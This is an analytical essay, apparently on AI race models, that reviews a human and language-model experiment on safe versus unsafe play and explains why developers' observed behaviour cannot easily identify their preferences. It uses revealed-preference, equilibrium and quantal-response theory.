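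Money can also explain why a player might be more careful when ahead. Suppose a player leads by a full step before the last of nine rounds, and so will win either way. An Unsafe move earns 1.4 more but adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing about 110, an average loss of about 11. A player who trails by a full step cannot catch up in that round and faces no setback, so an Unsafe move earns the extra 1.4 without risk. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute Unsafe play partly to a "fear of falling behind", but they did not measure fear, and their results could arise without it.

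People behaved the same at 60 and 90 per cent, which is harder to explain. At 60 per cent, a player expects to earn more by playing Unsafe once more than the rival, however often the rival plays it, until both play Unsafe in all nine rounds and expect 27 each. Players who want to maximise their money should therefore play Unsafe more often at 60 per cent than at 90. Prospect theory's unequal weighting of probabilities would shrink this difference but not remove it. Perhaps most players did not do the arithmetic and followed a rule of thumb, such as copying the rival.

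### Four strategies and a lot of noise

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which players copy strategies that earn more. It has four:

- Always Safe;
- Always Unsafe;
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then repeats the rival's last move;
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then repeats the rival's last move.

In a population of 100, one player at a time compares earnings with another. If the other's strategy A earns f(A) and the player's own strategy B earns f(B), the player switches to A with probability

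1/(1 + exp(−β(f(A) − f(B)))).

The number β measures how strongly earnings influence players' choice of strategy. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random. When β is 2, a player has an 88 per cent probability of switching to a strategy that earns 1 more. At this β, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60 per cent and Conditionally Safe when it is 90 per cent. The predicted shares of Unsafe moves at these three risk levels are 99, 98 and 2 per cent.

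People chose very differently, playing Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. To fit these shares, the researchers set the rate of random switching at 5 per cent and had to lower β to 0.01. At that value, a player has a 50.2 per cent chance of adopting a strategy that earns 1 more, and only a 62 per cent chance of adopting one that earns 50 more. If earnings had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common and players would choose Unsafe half the time. The observed shares are not far above half, so the model's fit is weak evidence that people use these four strategies.

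The short list of strategies also makes cooperation look more stable than it is. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the model's only equilibrium is for both players to use Conditionally Safe, which gives each a payoff of 59. But a player whose rival uses that strategy can expect about 61 by playing Safe in every round except the fifth, the first in which the race can end. There is a 20 per cent chance that it ends then, before the rival can respond. The gain is worth only about 5 pence, so few people would notice it.

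### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each risk level. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for five of the models and for people, leaving out people's first round.

| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
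|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22 and 33 per cent of the first five rounds. Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Its average implies that it also stayed Safe at 60 per cent. Two identical players earn the most this way, because playing Unsafe throughout gives each of them 61 when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 and 7 when it is 90, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

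Each model kept to a narrower range of behaviour than people did. Pham and colleagues found eleven typical patterns in players' first five rounds, although 13 per cent of the players' records, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. People showed all eleven, while every race by Opus 5 fell into two of them and 95 per cent of those by GPT-5-nano fell into three. But this compares 340 different people with many runs of each model, and one person who played 30 races might be just as repetitive. The differences between models are more informative, because a researcher who simulated an AI race with one model could get the opposite result with another.

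The instructions matter at least as much. Pham and colleagues told models how their company's executive felt about risk, on a six-level scale from cautious to risk-loving. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.015). When a model plays recklessly because it was told to, its behaviour reveals little about how people with that attitude would act.

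The models may not always have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Larger models would probably do better, but this result does not show that any of the seven would.

Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Extra rivals had no consistent effect, although they made the gain from an Unsafe move much larger. Over nine rounds at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, five companies that all stay Safe get 18 each, because they split the prize five ways and lose 0.2 in every round. If one of them played Unsafe once,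 it would expect about 90. With two companies, the same move raises earnings from 59 to 99.

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead. When the instructions described an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because Unsafe moves put a company in front, which would also help to explain the mixed results for people.

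### Small stakes and private risk

The prize in the human experiment was worth £2, and an Unsafe move earned an extra 2.8 pence in that round. With so little at stake, players may have chosen Unsafe out of boredom or curiosity. Developers have far more reason to think carefully, and employ people to do it. The results for biathletes and finance professionals suggest that experience and higher stakes do not make people indifferent to rivals, but they do not show how much rivals would affect decisions in an AI company.

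The players were mostly young adults, with an average age of 28, and answered to no colleagues, investors or regulators. They could not talk to their rivals, negotiate a pause or inspect each other's work beforehand. Every pair played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment could not measure how much less Unsafe play there would have been without a rival. The results are stronger evidence that ordinary people respond to a competitor's carelessness than that competition causes carelessness in the first place.

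The largest difference between this game and an AI race is that one player's setback does not harm the other. Changing this rule would have little effect, because a loser who has played nine Safe rounds has only about 9 to lose. Even the winner risks little beyond the prize. In an AI catastrophe, both sides would also lose everything they had before the race began. Suppose each player started with 500 that a setback would destroy. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent and with a Safe rival, playing one Unsafe round would then be worth 549 and staying Safe 559, so a player who wanted only money would stay Safe. Such a player would switch from Unsafe to Safe once the starting sum reached about four times the prize. How often people choose Unsafe when they can lose only their winnings is therefore a poor guide to what they would do if they could lose much more.

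## Whether observed behaviour can tell the explanations apart

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't directly observe a developer's payoffs and beliefs, so several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Economists call this an identification problem. Data identify a feature of a model, such as enmity or present bias, if only one value of that feature could have produced the data. To show that a model of the AI race needs a nonlinear payoff or inconsistent preferences, researchers would have to find behaviour that no model without that feature can produce.

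### One choice, four explanations

Suppose a developer is behind its rivals, who will keep going regardless of what it does. Racing instead of holding back raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 25 per cent, and gives the developer a 10 per cent chance of finishing first if there is no catastrophe. Its enmity is 0.3, so it values a catastrophe at 0, a rival's safe success at 0.7 and its own safe success at 1.

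Holding back: 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56

Racing: 0.75 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.55

The developer should hold back, but observers see it race. Each row of the table changes one assumption, and any one of these changes is enough to explain why it races.

| Explanation | Changed assumption | Holding back | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity | Enmity is 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Low believed risk | The developer thinks racing raises the risk only to 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
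| Rank prize | The market rewards a small lead more, so racing gives a 20% chance of winning | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Distorted probabilities | The developer uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weights for gains | 0.43 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the developer treats an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe as 61 per cent and a 75 per cent chance as 57 per cent, so the extra danger looks smaller than it is. It also treats its 7.5 per cent chance of winning safely as 16 per cent.

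A rank prize can also leave the loser with less money. A developer whose revenue would halve if it came second behaves as if it had an enmity of 0.5.

Three further observations would separate the four explanations. First, if the rivals' systems become safe, holding back carries no risk and racing carries 5 per cent. Racing still adds five points of risk, but the developer with distorted probabilities now holds back (0.70 against 0.61) because it puts great weight on the loss of certainty. The other three still race. If evaluators then convince the developers that racing adds five points, the one that had underestimated the danger also holds back. Finally, if the rivals agree to share revenue so that second place pays as well as first, a developer that was racing for the money stops, while one that dislikes its rival continues.

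These comparisons assume that a developer's values stay the same from one choice to the next. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, made that assumption about households choosing deductibles for three kinds of insurance, which let them calculate a range for each household's preferences. The assumption is more likely to be wrong for a company whose leaders, investors and technology change within months.

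### How little utility maximisation rules out

Suppose a unit of capability research costs 2 in the first quarter and a unit of safety research costs 1. A developer buys four units of capability and one of safety for 9, although one of capability and four of safety would have cost only 6. In the second quarter the prices swap, and the developer buys one unit of capability and four of safety, again spending 9 when the other combination would have cost 6. Each time it could have bought the other combination and had money left over, so if it always values having more, no utility function fits both choices.

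In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that utility maximisation rules out only purchases that form a cycle like this one, of any length. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, purchases without such a cycle always fit some continuous, increasing utility function. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the prices and quantities, and that the buyer prefers more to less. Without the second assumption, any data would fit a buyer who is indifferent between everything.

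Purchases that pass Afriat's test also fit a concave utility function, so they cannot show that a buyer's utility is convex. Choices between gambles with known probabilities can reveal more about curvature, and Dziewulski and colleagues list separate tests for expected utility and exponential discounting, but nobody offers AI developers a series of such gambles. Developers' spending also grows too fast for Afriat's test to detect inconsistent preferences. If each year's purchases cost more than the developer could have afforded the year before, its choices cannot form the cycle that would fail the test, whatever it buys.

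A model can fit even more behaviour if it can also assume whatever beliefs it needs. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, proves that any sequence of actions can maximise expected utility if the observer knows neither the payoffs nor the beliefs. For example, a developer might race and pause in alternate months. All its choices are optimal if it gets a utility of 1 for racing when the danger is low or pausing when it is high, and 0 otherwise, and if it thinks the danger is probably low in every month it races and probably high in every month it pauses. A change in beliefs can therefore always explain an apparent reversal of preferences, unless there is independent evidence of what the developer believed. Zambrano cites a result by Larry Epstein that refuting the theory requires choices from at least two different sets of options, made with the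 same beliefs.

### Equilibria that fit almost anything

In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player maximises its expected utility given its beliefs about what it does not know, and those beliefs are consistent with how the others play. Ledyard (1986), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, found that this rules out very little behaviour. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does better whatever the others do. If players avoid dominated strategies and give every possibility some chance, their behaviour can be made an equilibrium by changing their utilities without changing how they rank the outcomes.

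Suppose a developer gets a payoff of 3 if both sides pause, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. It thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to pause, so its expected payoff is 1.8 from pausing and 1.6 from racing, and it pauses. If a joint pause is worth 2.5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from pausing falls to 1.5 and the developer races. The order of the four outcomes is the same in both cases, so an observer who knows only that order and the developer's beliefs about its rival cannot predict what it will do.

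If racing alone is worth 4, racing is better whatever the rival does, and no change of this kind can make pausing the best choice. A developer pausing alone is therefore evidence against a one-move prisoner's dilemma. But a researcher can easily account for the pause by reordering the payoffs, for example by adding the value of a good reputation. A review of *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* in the MaRDI mathematics database quotes Ledyard's own view that the theory still has content, but only when combined with assumptions about utilities and beliefs.

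Even exact knowledge of the payoffs may not be enough to explain observed behaviour. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both equilibria when the hazard is intermediate. Two industries with identical payoffs and beliefs could therefore behave in opposite ways, and an observer would be wrong to attribute the difference to their preferences.

Allowing for mistakes makes a model more realistic but can also make it harder to refute. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players usually choose better options but sometimes make errors, and everyone takes the others' errors into account. In the most common version, a player chooses option j with probability

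p(j) = exp(λu(j)) / (exp(λu(1)) + exp(λu(2)) + …),

where u(j) is the option's average utility given how often the other players choose each of their own options. If λ is 0, players choose at random. As λ grows, errors disappear and behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing is worth 1 more than pausing whatever the rival does. With λ = 1, developers race 73 per cent of the time. A researcher could fit any other observed share above one half exactly by choosing another λ. A share below one half would refute this version, because players would be choosing the worse option more often than the better one.

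Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that this last restriction comes entirely from the assumptions about errors. The formula requires errors that are independent and have the same distribution for every option. If a researcher drops either requirement, while still assuming that errors average zero, the theory fits any behaviour in any finite game, as long as players use every option at least occasionally. For example, the theory fits developers who race only 20 per cent of the time if they overestimate the value of pausing by 1.5 on four occasions out of five and underestimate it by 6 on the fifth. These errors average zero, and developers pause whenever they overestimate.

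A good fit in one game is therefore uninformative without strong assumptions about the errors. Haile and colleagues recommend comparing several games while keeping the distribution of errors fixed. If λ stays at 1 and the gain from racing doubles from 1 to 2, for instance, racing should rise from 73 to 88 per cent of choices. They note that researchers have often estimated a new λ for each version of a game, so the comparison no longer tests the theory. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed restrictions that make the theory testable, including that players choose better options more often. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that assumes no particular formula for the errors and applied it to laboratory data. These methods need players to repeat several games with known payoffs, but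 the AI race is a single game with unknown payoffs.

### Bad aims or bad planning

A developer that races may want to race, or it may want safety and be bad at pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. (Stuart Armstrong is also a co-author of the 2013 race model.) They describe an agent by a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns what it wants into actions. If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour. A developer that always races may:

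- want to win, and always choose the best means;
- want to lose, and always choose the worst means;
- want nothing, and race out of habit.

All three developers act identically in every situation, so watching them for longer would not help.

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation when several fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the agent. Reversing both the agent's aim and its planning adds almost nothing to the program, so wanting to lose is about as simple an explanation as wanting to win. The program for racing out of habit is among the shortest. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic description of a person would be longer than these absurd ones because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Their results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since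 someone could invent one that makes the realistic description very short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as sensible behaviour. People make these assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. Almost everyone assumes that AI executives do not want to die, which is enough to reject the idea that they are skilfully pursuing extinction. It is less clear how much the executives would sacrifice to avoid a small risk of extinction, and observers' assumptions about this differ.

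The argument also applies to what developers say. A public warning is also behaviour, and it reveals a belief only if we assume the speaker is usually sincere. Two people can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about developers' preferences because one takes the warnings literally and the other thinks they are marketing.

### Fit, parsimony and prediction

Adding parameters to a model almost always improves its fit, even if they correspond to nothing real. Suppose a researcher has twenty records of developers racing or pausing. A model with one parameter, for enmity, has a log-likelihood of −10 (a measure of fit, where closer to zero is better). Adding two parameters, for present bias and probability weighting, raises it to −9. The Akaike information criterion, a common way to penalise complexity, is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower values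 are better. It is 2 + 20 = 22 for the simple model and 6 + 18 = 24 for the larger one, so the improvement in fit does not justify the two extra parameters.

Counting parameters can be misleading, because one flexible parameter may fit more patterns than several rigid ones. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore test a model on randomly generated data sets. If it fits nearly all of them well, its success with real data means little. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends this measure and shows that, under its formula, a more general version of a model can never be more restrictive than the original. A model that adds distorted probabilities to expected utility will therefore fit a developer's past decisions at least as well as expected utility does, whether or not the developer distorts probabilities.

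The better test is to estimate a model on some decisions and use it to predict others. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) did this for choices between gambles, comparing expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods. The machine-learning methods predicted slightly better for most groups of people when trained on members of the same group. When they were used to predict a different group's choices, their errors could be much larger than those of the economic models. This difference almost disappeared when all the groups had faced the same gambles.

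By the same standard, a model fitted to OpenAI's conduct should also predict Anthropic's, preferably in a situation that neither company has faced. Gan's contest term has not passed such a test. He fitted it to an assumed racing speed, which determines only the product of decisiveness and the prize's share of the stakes, not either one separately. Tests of parsimony and prediction can show that a model fits by accident, but they cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

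### Patterns and explanations

Each column of the table describes a developer that races for only one reason, and shows whether that reason predicts, allows or excludes other behaviour. The column for simple payoffs includes enmity. In the columns for convex utility and low believed risk, the effect is strong enough to make the developer prefer racing to a joint pause.

| Behaviour | Simple payoffs | Rank prize | Convex utility | Low believed risk | Prospect theory | Present bias | Divided organisation |
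|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely puts the risk at 10% or more | Allows | Allows | Allows | Excludes | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Wants a common slowdown and races until it comes | Predicts | Predicts | Excludes | Excludes | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Pauses alone for a few weeks | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Takes more risk when behind | Allows | Predicts | Allows | Allows | Predicts | Allows | Allows |
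| Does so even when rank brings no reward | Allows | Excludes | Allows | Excludes | Predicts | Excludes | Allows |
| Loosens a public promise when it falls due | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Predicts | Allows |
| Reverses a private plan without new information | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Allows | Predicts | Allows |
| Carries on after every rival has verifiably stopped | Allows | Allows | Predicts | Predicts | Allows | Predicts | Allows |

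Some of these marks are matters of judgement. Prospect theory, for example, allows a developer to reverse a private plan because the developer's reference point may shift, but it does not predict when. Simple payoffs allow a developer to take more risk when behind, even without a reward for rank, because a developer with high enmity dislikes the rival's success for its own sake.

The best-documented behaviour, in the first three rows of the table and the sixth, can be explained without inconsistent preferences. If a company reversed a private plan without new information, the explanation would have to be either inconsistent preferences or disagreement among its members. No pattern in the table counts against such disagreement, so it is a weak explanation without evidence from inside the company of who wanted what.

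The table also shows that it is hard to establish that a rank prize is necessary, because simple payoffs allow nearly all the behaviour that a rank prize does. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know how much money a developer expects to lose by coming second.

### Observations that would settle more

If all of a developer's rivals verifiably stopped, its response would be especially informative. A developer that was racing only because it feared losing would stop too, while one that thought the risk was low or valued control very steeply would continue. A present-biased developer would agree to stop but keep putting it off. No such stop has happened. News of OpenAI's suspended work and of Anthropic's suspended releases came out on the same day, so it is hard to tell whether either company was responding to the other.

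A partial slowdown could also help to measure the commercial prize. In Gan's model, if one of three equally advanced developers slows down slightly, the other two slow down too when the prize is more than three times the value of the business that each developer keeps anyway, and speed up when it is less. Gan's baseline assumes a ratio of exactly three, at which neither changes speed.

Researchers could also look for cases where the estimated risk changes but competition stays the same. The human experiment of July 2026 varied the risk in this way, but only for small, private losses. OpenAI's pause over its Astra model suggests that the company responds to evidence of risk, but public pressure may also have changed after the break-in at Hugging Face. Developers test many models for dangerous abilities, so they could make a cleaner comparison by looking at how they treated models that scored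 just above and just below a threshold in the same month.

Distorted probabilities are especially hard to distinguish from mistaken ones. According to *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013), researchers can tell them apart if the options have more than two possible outcomes and the order of the outcomes, from best to worst, differs between options. An AI race has more than two outcomes, but catastrophe is nearly always the worst of them, so the order rarely changes enough.

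Evidence of inconsistent preferences over time would have to come from decisions that were not meant to impress anyone. There is no public record of a developer secretly binding only itself, or of one reversing a private plan while its beliefs stayed the same. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy gives dates and reasons, but not the probabilities its leaders had in mind at the time. Without those probabilities, Zambrano's result applies, and a change of belief can explain every revision.

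Internal forecasts would fill much of this gap. Before each major decision, a developer could record its estimates of the risk, of its chance of finishing first, and of its revenue if it came first or second. The risk estimate would show whether it was racing because it thought the danger was small. Its estimated chance of finishing first would show whether it was overconfident, and the revenue estimates would show how far the prize depended on rank. Repeated forecasts would also show whether anything had changed before the developer broke a promise. Developers probably already make revenue forecasts for their investors, but hardly any of this material is public. The internal data that Anthropic gave METR concerned the speed of development. Musk's lawsuit produced Sutskever's testimony about OpenAI's board, so courts may be able to obtain forecasts that companies would not publish voluntarily.
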